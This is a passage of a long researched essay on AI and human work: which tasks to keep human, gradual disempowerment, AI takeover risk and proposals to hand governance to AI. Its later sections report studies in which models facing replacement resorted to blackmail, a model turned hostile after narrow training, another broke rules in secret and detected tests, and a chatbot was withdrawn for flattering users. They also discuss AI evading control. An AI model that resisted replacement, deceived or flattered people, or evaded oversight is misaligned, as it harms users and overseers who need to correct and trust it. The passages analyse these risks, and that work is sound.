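People could still play chess in Bostrom's world, though they would have to agree on what kind of brain each player may have. Medicine could not continue, because giving a researcher a purpose, as the sad friend does for the climber, would require somebody to keep a disease going or hide the cure, which would be monstrous.

Bostrom's better answer is that people could have meaningful lives without producing anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that meaning requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. It may well be enough for a father whose daughter has just recovered from an illness, and he won't care much who found the drug that cured her. It is harder to see how appreciation would satisfy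 someone who wanted to be the one who helped. Hammerton also points out that Bostrom never says how to weigh great pleasure against lost meaning, so it remains unclear whether the pleasure in his utopia would make up for the loss.

### Less work and better work

In *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), the Leeds economist David Spencer thinks that both defenders and critics of work exaggerate. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want to protect jobs from automation because jobs give life meaning, and they call basic income defeatist. Spencer objects that they have little to say about how much of life a full-time job takes up. Post-work writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want full automation because they think most work is meaningless, but plenty of workers disagree. Spencer would use technology to shorten the working week and make the remaining work more creative, an idea he traces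 to Karl Marx and William Morris. He thinks workers would need real control over the machines to achieve this, so he doesn't expect it soon, though recent trials of a four-day week give him some hope.

The evidence on wellbeing fits Spencer's position better than either of those he criticises. Lottery winners mostly keep their jobs and work a bit less, and volunteers get most of the benefit from an hour or two. But his proposal depends on there being work for people to do. A hospital might gladly keep a nurse for two days a week if she does something the machines can't. Under full automation, it would be keeping her only for her own sake, and she would know it. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave young men government jobs planting trees that nobody else was going to plant. No study has tested whether such a job would do people as much good if a machine could quickly do the same work.

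The 67% are wrong if they mean that people need to be paid to have a purpose, since millions of retirees have one without a job. They have much better reason to fear losing a job they wanted to keep while their neighbours keep theirs, and an income alone would not make up for that. The fear of being no use to anyone is harder to judge, but research on volunteering gives it some support, because volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. For example, driving his neighbours to hospital every Tuesday can give a retired man a purpose, but if a self-driving car could take them, he would keep that purpose only if they preferred to go with him.

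## Which tasks should people keep even if machines do them better?

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Someone who typed that they were unhappy might be asked how long they had felt that way. Users began treating it as a sympathetic companion, which alarmed Weizenbaum. A contemporary review in SAILDART (1976), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, reports that their reaction moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

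In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that whether a computer can do a task and whether it should are separate questions. Just Tech's short summary of the book describes his distinction between deciding, which is calculation that somebody could program, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like compassion. He wanted to keep computers away from many decisions. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples.

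Weizenbaum had two arguments for keeping some tasks from computers. The first was that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so computers shouldn't be given tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer hold if somebody built a wise machine. The second was that some work, including therapy, depends on respect, understanding and love between people, so a program shouldn't take it over however well it performs. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Even if he was right, that doesn't affect Weizenbaum's second argument.

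### Four reasons and what would defeat them

People usually give one of four reasons for keeping a task human: a machine would do it worse or nobody could check its work, someone has to be accountable, the value lies in a person doing it, or people need the practice.

Evidence can dispel the worry that machines will do a task badly if the results can be measured. Lift operators had a good case until automatic lifts reliably stopped level with the floor. The worry is much harder to dispel when nobody can measure the outcome. Weizenbaum thought large AI programs were incomprehensible, and the St Andrews notes illustrate this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. You may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move. This hardly matters in chess, because everyone can see who won, but nobody can fight a war twice to find out whether the other plan was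 better. A human general's plan is hard to check for the same reason, so this difficulty only counts against a machine if people's work is easier to check or their mistakes are less dangerous.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, holds that only human beings are moral agents, and that ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI must rest with the people who make them. Someone can be responsible for a task without doing it. A railway company, for example, is answerable for its automated signals. It is enough that someone who can change or stop the system accepts the blame and compensates the victims when it causes harm. Putting a powerless employee next to the machine to take the blame doesn't help. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

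When a task's value lies in a person doing it, people have a reason to keep it even if a machine would do it better. Hardly anyone would send a robot to a friend's funeral in their place, even if it spoke more eloquently. Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome in February 2026 not to use AI to write their homilies, because preaching means sharing one's own faith and AI has none to share. This reason doesn't apply when the people concerned don't care who does the work, as with sorting the post. It would also be weaker if machines could care about people. The Vatican rules that out, partly because it thinks the body plays a central role in emotion, but anyone who thinks digital minds are possible will be less sure.

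There is some direct evidence that people need practice to keep their skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, the doctors found at least one growth in 22% of patients when working without the AI, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Losing a skill matters only if people may need it again, which can be hard to predict. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed. People can also practise without doing the real task, as pilots do in simulators, so the need for practice is often a reason for more training rather than a ban on automation.

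### The religious and humanist case

Besides wanting someone to be answerable, the Vatican wants AI to assist human judgement rather than replace it. It opposes a future in which technology increasingly replaces human work, because it sees work as a way for people to grow and contribute to a shared life. It also warns that AI can leave workers with repetitive tasks under automated surveillance. It still sees immense potential for AI in medicine, including better diagnosis and care for people in isolated places.

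The Vatican bases its position on the belief that people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever they can or can't do. This protects people whom machines outperform, but it also weakens the case for reserving tasks for people. If an unconscious patient has full dignity, so does an accountant whose work has gone to a machine. The Vatican therefore needs its separate claim that work helps people grow, but volunteering or raising children might do that just as well as a job.

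Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV explained that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Secular humanists have reached a similar position. Humanists International, a worldwide federation of humanist groups, adopted its Luxembourg Declaration in July 2025. The declaration calls for AI never to displace human judgement and for humans to keep making the decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

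That is a very broad rule. A driver approaching a zebra crossing makes decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

### The cost of keeping a human driver

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the cars drove in only four metropolitan areas, none with much snow. The distance is also too short to compare deaths directly. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would average less than one death over that distance.

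Road crashes kill roughly 37,000 Americans a year. If automating every car prevented only a third of those deaths, it would save about 12,000 lives a year. A law that reserved driving for people would allow those deaths to continue, so its supporters have to explain what justifies them.

None of the four reasons comes close to justifying keeping driving as a human task. Anyone can check how safe the cars are by counting crashes. Companies can be held accountable. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi firm owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise later admitted to filing a false report, and General Motors closed the service. People who love driving can do it on a track, and people need to stay in practice only if they might have to take over from the car.

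### A criminal sentence

Part of a judge's work is prediction, which machines may well do better. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York bail decisions, in which judges must estimate whether a defendant will return to court. In their simulation, using the algorithm would have let the city jail up to 42% fewer people before trial without more defendants failing to appear. Keeping these decisions entirely human therefore also harms people, because some defendants are jailed unnecessarily.

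Judges are also inconsistent. In a 1974 experiment, federal judges in and around New York received identical case files. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. A machine could at least treat the same case the same way every time.

But a sentence also expresses how much punishment someone deserves, and no later event shows whether a seven-year sentence was right, so better prediction removes the objection only for the part of a sentence that depends on risk. The Vatican objects to judging people by data about their past because this can leave out mercy and the hope that people change. A programmer could build in leniency by having the system take a year off for remorse. The prisoner would get out earlier, but mercy normally means that someone who could rightly punish a person chooses not to, and it isn't obvious who would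 be making that choice.

The need for someone answerable is stronger in criminal sentencing than in driving. Passengers mainly want to arrive alive, while a defendant is owed reasons from someone who has listened and could have decided otherwise. The state is also acting against the defendant's will, in everyone's name. This matters less when the penalty is small, and most people accept a speeding fine from a camera as long as they can take it to court. For a prison sentence, it is better for a machine to estimate the risk and flag sentences that are out of line with similar cases, and for a judge to decide and explain. Judges would need to keep sentencing some cases unaided, or they would gradually lose the ability to notice when the machine was wrong.

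### What European law reserves

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder for companies to avoid the rule by adding a human signature at the end.

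The European Commission wants to loosen this rule, which AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes as a general ban. Governments were more cautious at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position and must then negotiate with the Council, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

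Criminal courts fall under a separate directive with a similar ban. The AI Act also covers them, as its high-risk uses include the administration of justice, education, employment and law enforcement, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The European Union postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses DLA Piper lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Models of a system already on the market by then can generally stay in use unless their design changes significantly.

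Neither article reserves a whole task for people. Article 22 gives individuals a claim to a human decision in some cases, and Article 14 ensures that somebody can intervene, but intervening may not improve the result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave American doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't, while GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors weren't examining real patients, but the results suggest that much of a machine's advantage can be lost when a person makes the final decision.

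### The care of a dying patient

When a woman is dying of cancer, the case for having a person care for her varies a lot from task to task. If a machine can adjust her morphine more accurately than her nurse can, she will be in less pain, and it would be cruel to stop it to protect the nurse's sense of vocation. Estimating how long she has left is also a good candidate for automation. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) found that doctors overestimated the survival of terminally ill patients by a factor of about five. The doctors were less accurate the longer they had known the patient, so the closeness that makes a doctor good company seems to make these estimates less accurate.

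The Vatican holds that treatment decisions must always remain with a human person, not AI. A patient who understands a machine's advice and stops chemotherapy meets that requirement, because she has made the decision herself, even if no doctor would have recommended it. The rule matters more when she can no longer speak, because her family may want someone who knew her to decide, and may need to be able to ask that person about it years later. If a machine could predict her wishes better than her husband could, it would still be useful to him, since he may be afraid of getting the decision wrong.

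Another task is sitting with a patient. The Vatican warns that replacing the relationship between patients and carers would deepen the loneliness of illness, and Pope Leo told a medical congress in November 2025 that AI in healthcare should improve relations between people as well as the care itself. If a patient wants to hold her daughter's hand, a better machine won't change that. But at three in the morning the only alternative to a machine may be an empty room, and some patients would prefer the machine. The danger is that a hospital will buy the machine and then cut the night staff. Automation could equally free nurses from paperwork and give them time to sit with patients, and the outcome depends more on budgets than on AI.

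### The design of the next AI system

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out limits on automation in a statement of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He was responding to a report that some people at his company favoured handing decisions to AI. He called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea, but said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks. He said automation would save many lives but might go too far in four areas.

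One was AI building AI, because AI could then improve faster than people can control or adjust to. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Another was safety research, where AI is a valuable tool but people may not be able to trust its work. He also thought society might slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt to job losses. Finally, people may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better, to stay engaged in what matters to them.

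The limit on job disruption would justify keeping a task human only until people had adapted. The limit for activities people enjoy protects amateur cellists but not professionals, who need customers to prefer human players too. Amodei didn't want any single authority to set these limits, and expected governments, companies and consumers each to settle some of them. His first two limits are more striking because they restrict the use of AI in his own business, which sells automation.

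Better machines also help least with those two tasks. A better driver has fewer crashes, which everyone can see. But if an AI system has acquired aims its developers didn't intend, greater ability could make it better at passing their tests and at building the same aims into its successor. Checking it with a second AI helps only if people have an independent reason to trust the second one. Someone still has to be answerable, too. Cruise could lose its permits, but no penalty would repair a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei and others fear. Researchers also need practice, because if they stop understanding how the systems work, their supervision will become a formality. By contrast, almost nobody would mind whether a person or a machine wrote the training code if they could be sure it was safe.

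In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that pursue goals people have set, systems that also adapt to a changing environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They argue that the last kind should never operate without responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on this rule because some of their reasons for it, including the threat to human survival, don't expire. They are right that a date would be arbitrary, but the threat depends on whether people can verify what a system is aiming at, and that could change. A ban on unsupervised operation until someone outside the company that built the system can verify its aims would address the same worry without committing people to refusing its help for ever.

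Refusing to automate AI research has a downside too, because slower research could delay cures. The delay might be acceptable if people let machines do most of the work of designing AI but kept the decisions about what to build and when to stop. According to thezvi, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, but this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has more modestly proposed that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have already automated.

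## How might people be displaced without having chosen it?

A country could agree on which tasks to keep for people and still see AI take them over, because thousands of firms, families and public offices make the decisions, each for its own reasons. People could gradually lose their influence this way without any machine rebelling. They could also lose it suddenly, if AI systems with aims of their own took control. Assessing these two dangers requires different evidence, and a good response to one may not help with the other.

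### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that people could gradually lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any revolt by machines. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to run. For example, an employer has to offer tolerable conditions because staff can leave. If AI can do the work, including deciding what to buy and where to invest, the employer no longer has that reason.

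Culture also depends on people, so an idea that stops its followers from working or having children usually dies out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have a handful. But AI systems could keep producing songs, videos and companions that promote such an idea even if its human followers fared badly.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 40% of British men could not vote when the First World War began. Parliament gave nearly all of them the vote in 1918, after many had fought. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, the commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with automated weapons and tax revenue from automated firms would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation.

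Weakness in one system can then spread to the others. Suppose AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. Ministers become reluctant to regulate them, so the companies automate more jobs, and those who lose them have less money to support a party or newspaper that might object. At present, voters can restrain companies through the law, and customers can boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these checks would fail together.

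Oil-rich states offer a partial test of whether governments turn against citizens whose taxes they don't need, since they can live on oil revenue instead. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes doesn't necessarily turn against them. The test is only partial because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

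### When a strike costs nobody anything

Anton Leicht writes in *AI & Jobs* that workers replaced by AI would lose leverage, the power to defend arrangements that suit them. Nurses can put pressure on a hospital by striking only while it still needs their work. Leicht doesn't think workers' spending would make up for this loss. If they lived on welfare payments, the government could cancel the payments and leave the tax money with the owners of AI companies, and total spending would stay about the same. Giving everyone a share of the world's computing power would have the same weakness, because a government could confiscate the shares of people who had no other leverage.

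In the most cynical version of this argument, rights and welfare are a "thin veneer" over economic power. Leicht rejects it, but he also doubts the optimism of Mechanize, whose founders expect welfare to keep growing with wealth. He thinks institutions would last for some years out of habit and then decay. Taxpayers support welfare partly because they can imagine losing their own jobs. Owners who had never faced that risk might come to see everyone else as freeloaders, even if supporting them cost very little. Leicht's example is foreign aid, which the American government cut even though it was a tiny part of the budget.

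But recipients of foreign aid can't vote in American elections. Pensioners can't strike either, yet governments often treat them very well. Since the early 2010s, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. Landlords also keep their income and influence without working. These examples are good reasons to doubt that people would lose their rights along with their jobs. They are weaker evidence about full automation, because pensioners have working children who expect pensions of their own, and landlords rely on courts and police forces made up of people. We have not yet seen how either group would fare in a country where the state needed hardly anyone.

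People might also fight back while they still have leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for scenarios in which each change reinforces the danger and societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very powerful AI could provoke serious conflict, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

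In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios needed scripts. Resistance is therefore a strong response to gradual disempowerment if it comes early, but a poor one if people wait until nobody needs their work. Leicht worries that people will wait, because institutions that decay slowly give little warning.

### A day's delay

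Competition can make it expensive to keep people in charge, even when everyone would prefer to. Suppose two online clothes shops use the same AI to change their prices, designs and advertising. Each change takes a day to make and test, and raises profits by 0.1%. In one shop, a manager approves every change, which takes another day. Over 360 days, that shop makes 180 changes and its profits rise by about 20%. Its rival skips the approval, makes 360 changes and raises its profits by about 43%. After four years, the rival's profits are twice as large. The manager could justify the delay only by preventing mistakes that would otherwise cost her shop about a sixth of its profits each year.

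The delay holds the shop back more as the AI gets faster. If a change takes an hour, the rival can make 24 a day, while the shop with the manager needs 25 hours for each one. Her approval used to halve the number of changes the shop could make. Now it cuts that number by 96%, even though she works as quickly as before.

She could approve changes in batches, or set limits within which the AI may act alone. Her shop would recover much of its speed, but she would know less about each change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the manager can stay in control without approving any prices, as long as she can decide the shop's goals, find out what is happening and correct it. The paper also points out that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If the manager's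 reports arrive too late to act on, for example, there may be nobody in control of the shop.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turns the competitive argument into an evolutionary one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out that natural selection doesn't require genes or even reproduction. It requires three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. One shop's AI waits for approval and the other's doesn't.
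- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and training methods.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. The losing shop copies its rival's system, or closes.

Hendrycks expects the AI systems that spread most to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. For example, one company could tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's system has more options, so it will tend to make more money. Systems that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

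### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could meet Hendrycks's conditions but deny that this would make it selfish. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, mutations are blind, changes are mostly small, and animals inherit their traits from their parents, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and borrow freely from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can choose docile animals over aggressive ones. They also argue that fierce competition between companies doesn't have to produce ruthless products, citing aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete hard on price, yet flying has become much safer, partly because everyone notices a crash and it is terrible for business.

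*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI should turn out submissive because developers select it for usefulness. It argues that the more likely danger is that AI will flatter people with unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. But flattery also fits Hendrycks's argument, since he had warned that a product can spread by only appearing useful. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI partly blamed its decision to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Selection had favoured a trait that OpenAI didn't want, and OpenAI removed it. Developers would find it harder to remove a trait that was profitable and that few users noticed.

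The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, the AI researcher Luc Steels and their critic Boudry all agree that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels call this an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" scenario in which people decide which systems reproduce. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says he thinks the three exaggerate how close feral AI is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

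Such control might well prevent feral AI, but it wouldn't help the manager of the clothes shop. Her rival's AI is perfectly domesticated and does exactly what its owners want, which is to win customers from her. Domestication is a good reply to the prediction that AI will become selfish, but it barely weakens the competitive argument, because obedient AI can push people out of decisions just as well.

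### Who would still be in charge?

But the rival shop still has human owners. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an investor can let an AI manage a fortune without supervision and still collect the profits. If AI systems do all the work but own nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, their owners could keep copying them until competition drove wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

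Davidson therefore expects a few people to gain enormous power, rather than everyone to lose it. For everyone to lose power, the leaders of a few large states and AI companies would have to let competition take theirs, even though truthful AI advisers could warn them. There are few enough of these leaders to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough, so the number shouldn't be relied on much, but the reasoning behind it is sound, if limited.

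Rulers can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. English kings lost that control through conflict, not by delegating too much. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs knew what had happened to them. This history supports the fear of a struggle for power more than the fear that rulers will give power away without noticing.

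Davidson's reply does little for people who own nothing. They would have lost their influence to a few hundred other people instead of to machines, and might not notice much difference. Their best hope would be voting, since a majority can tax the owners and decide how governments use aligned AI as long as elections matter. But Leicht doubts that elections would still matter once voters had no other way to pressure a government.

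AI could also help ordinary people to organise, for instance by giving everyone a digital representative to negotiate for them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that companies would coordinate better. A landlord with 10,000 flats could give all of its AI agents the same instructions, while the tenants' 10,000 agents would each serve someone who wanted something different. Tenants already have this problem, though, and AI could make it far easier for them to find terms that most of them accept. They could then refuse to pay the rent, which would hurt the landlord. But better coordination only helps people who already have some leverage, as these tenants do.

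Davidson's strongest argument that gradual disempowerment could happen involves slightly misaligned AI. He imagines around 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that subtly flatter and manipulate their users. People come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects, and they prefer systems that play down what humanity is losing. Those who object use less AI, so they fall behind. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he isn't sure that slight misalignment would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. If those systems were honest, they would probably make progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, people would be facing hostile AI rather than gradual disempowerment.

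Because the drift would be slow, Davidson thinks most of the work on it can wait until people understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. Waiting is reasonable for problems people can reverse, but it is risky for the loss of leverage. By the time anyone has proof that governments are neglecting people they don't need, those people may be unable to do anything about it.

### A sudden takeover

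The argument that AI might suddenly take over depends on several premises. AI systems must become capable enough to overcome people's attempts to stop them. At least one must have aims its developers didn't intend, and gaining power must help it achieve those aims. People must also fail to contain it.

Progress in AI has made the premise about capability much easier to believe. Computers also have advantages that people can't match, such as the ability to copy themselves perfectly and to think much faster. Hendrycks calculates that for an AI thinking a million times faster than a person, one second would be like 11 days. That speed wouldn't make a factory quicker to build or a chemical quicker to react, but it would help with the institutions an AI would have to outwit, many of which run on human conversation.

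Instrumental convergence is the claim that power helps with almost any aim. Money and computing power are useful for nearly everything, and a system that has been switched off can't achieve much. As Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A system could act on this without having evolved by natural selection or hating people. Boudry and Friederich set the argument aside as outside the scope of their paper, so their comparison with domestic animals doesn't answer it. In Quillette, Boudry objects that the argument relies on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. He may be right that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal single-mindedly, but companies are working hard to build agents that pursue goals over long periods.

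The evidence that training can produce unintended aims is much better than when the open letter appeared in 2023. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models faced replacement or had instructions that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from every developer harmed the company in at least some cases, and in one test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 96% of the time. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

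Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing insecure computer code, the model gave hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. Training can also reduce bad behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate at which the model o3 secretly broke rules in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model had become better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the improvement.

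These experiments are good evidence that developers don't fully control what their models learn to pursue. A takeover would probably require a model with a lasting aim of its own, which it would pursue for months across many different situations, and the experiments are much weaker evidence that any such model exists.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of six steps leading to an existential catastrophe, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI capable of high-level planning and strategic action, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build it. He gave a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that were still attractive to use. He gave a 65% chance that some of those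 misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways, a 40% chance that this would grow until nearly all of humanity was permanently disempowered, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%, or about 10% if the first two steps are now treated as certain and the other numbers stay the same. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

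Other estimates come with less explicit reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. All of these numbers are personal judgements, and Carlsmith's are the most useful because a reader who disagrees can see which of his numbers to change.

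Most replies to the argument about gradual disempowerment don't work against the argument about a takeover. Neither owners nor voters can direct a system that has stopped obeying them. Pensioners keep their influence under governments run by people, but that doesn't show people would keep theirs under a hostile AI. Using AI to help people coordinate is more promising, but only if at least some of the systems are trustworthy and people can tell which ones. The stronger replies deny a premise of the takeover argument by claiming that developers will learn to give AI the aims they intend, or that people will keep enough physical control to stop a system that goes wrong.

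For now, people have considerable physical control. A hostile AI would need them to run power stations, repair cables and make computer chips, and they could refuse. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate those jobs too. Each company that does makes human cooperation a little less necessary, even if its own AI is perfectly obedient.

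## Should AI systems ever be given the power to govern?

Some people favour handover, which means deliberately giving AI systems the authority to govern, because they think people would be better off. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover", because he thought critics were confusing it with successionism. He considers successionism very bad and describes a successionist as someone who wants AI to take over even if it tramples on human interests. People who choose handover put human interests first and conclude that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests well.

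*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI system could seriously harm them and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when it acts without waiting for their approval. A government can do either without doing much of the other. A city that lets AI time its traffic lights, but can turn it off with a wall switch, has handed over decisions but hardly any trust. If a president personally writes every military order but depends on robot soldiers to carry them out, he or she has handed over an enormous amount of trust and no decisions.

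### The state as a service

Alexander holds the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals, by providing things such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that AI legislators seem wrong to many people because of a nationalist instinct that the leader should be one of their own.

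The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar argument about authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought an authority is normally legitimate if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. A swimmer who wants to live should obey a lifeguard who knows the currents. But Raz thought this applies only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for yourself, so the lifeguard has no authority over whom the swimmer marries. Governments make both kinds of decision. Most people would let a machine work out how high a flood barrier should be, but many would want a say in whether their country goes to war, even if they might get it wrong.

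Alexander arranges his proposals from weakest to strongest. The first, which he calls "Kemalist AI", would align the machines that replace soldiers to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. The danger is that a would-be tyrant with automated forces would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers who believe in democracy. Soviet commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991, but obedient machines would have done it. If a president alone commanded such machines, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If he needed the consent of the speaker and the military chiefs, they could stage one together. Alexander also considers requiring a majority of voters to approve every order with personal digital keys, but doubts that anyone would set this up.

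The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose history also shows what could go wrong. Officers who saw themselves as guardians of his republic overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the regime that followed the 1960 coup hanged the prime minister. An army loyal to democracy has to decide what democracy requires, for example when two candidates both say they won. Someone must be able to retrain the army if it decides badly, because otherwise its mistakes would be permanent, but whoever can retrain it controls it.

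Human armies also have the advantage that their members make up their own minds. Suppose a coup needs the help of ten commanders, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten will cooperate only about once in a thousand attempts. Ten copies of the same AI model would probably all decide the same way, so the coup would have a 50% chance. Buying the machines from several developers would reduce this risk. Even with these problems, Kemalist AI is the most persuasive of Alexander's proposals, because an automated army that obeys whoever holds the password is worse and because few countries would give up automated weapons while their rivals kept them.

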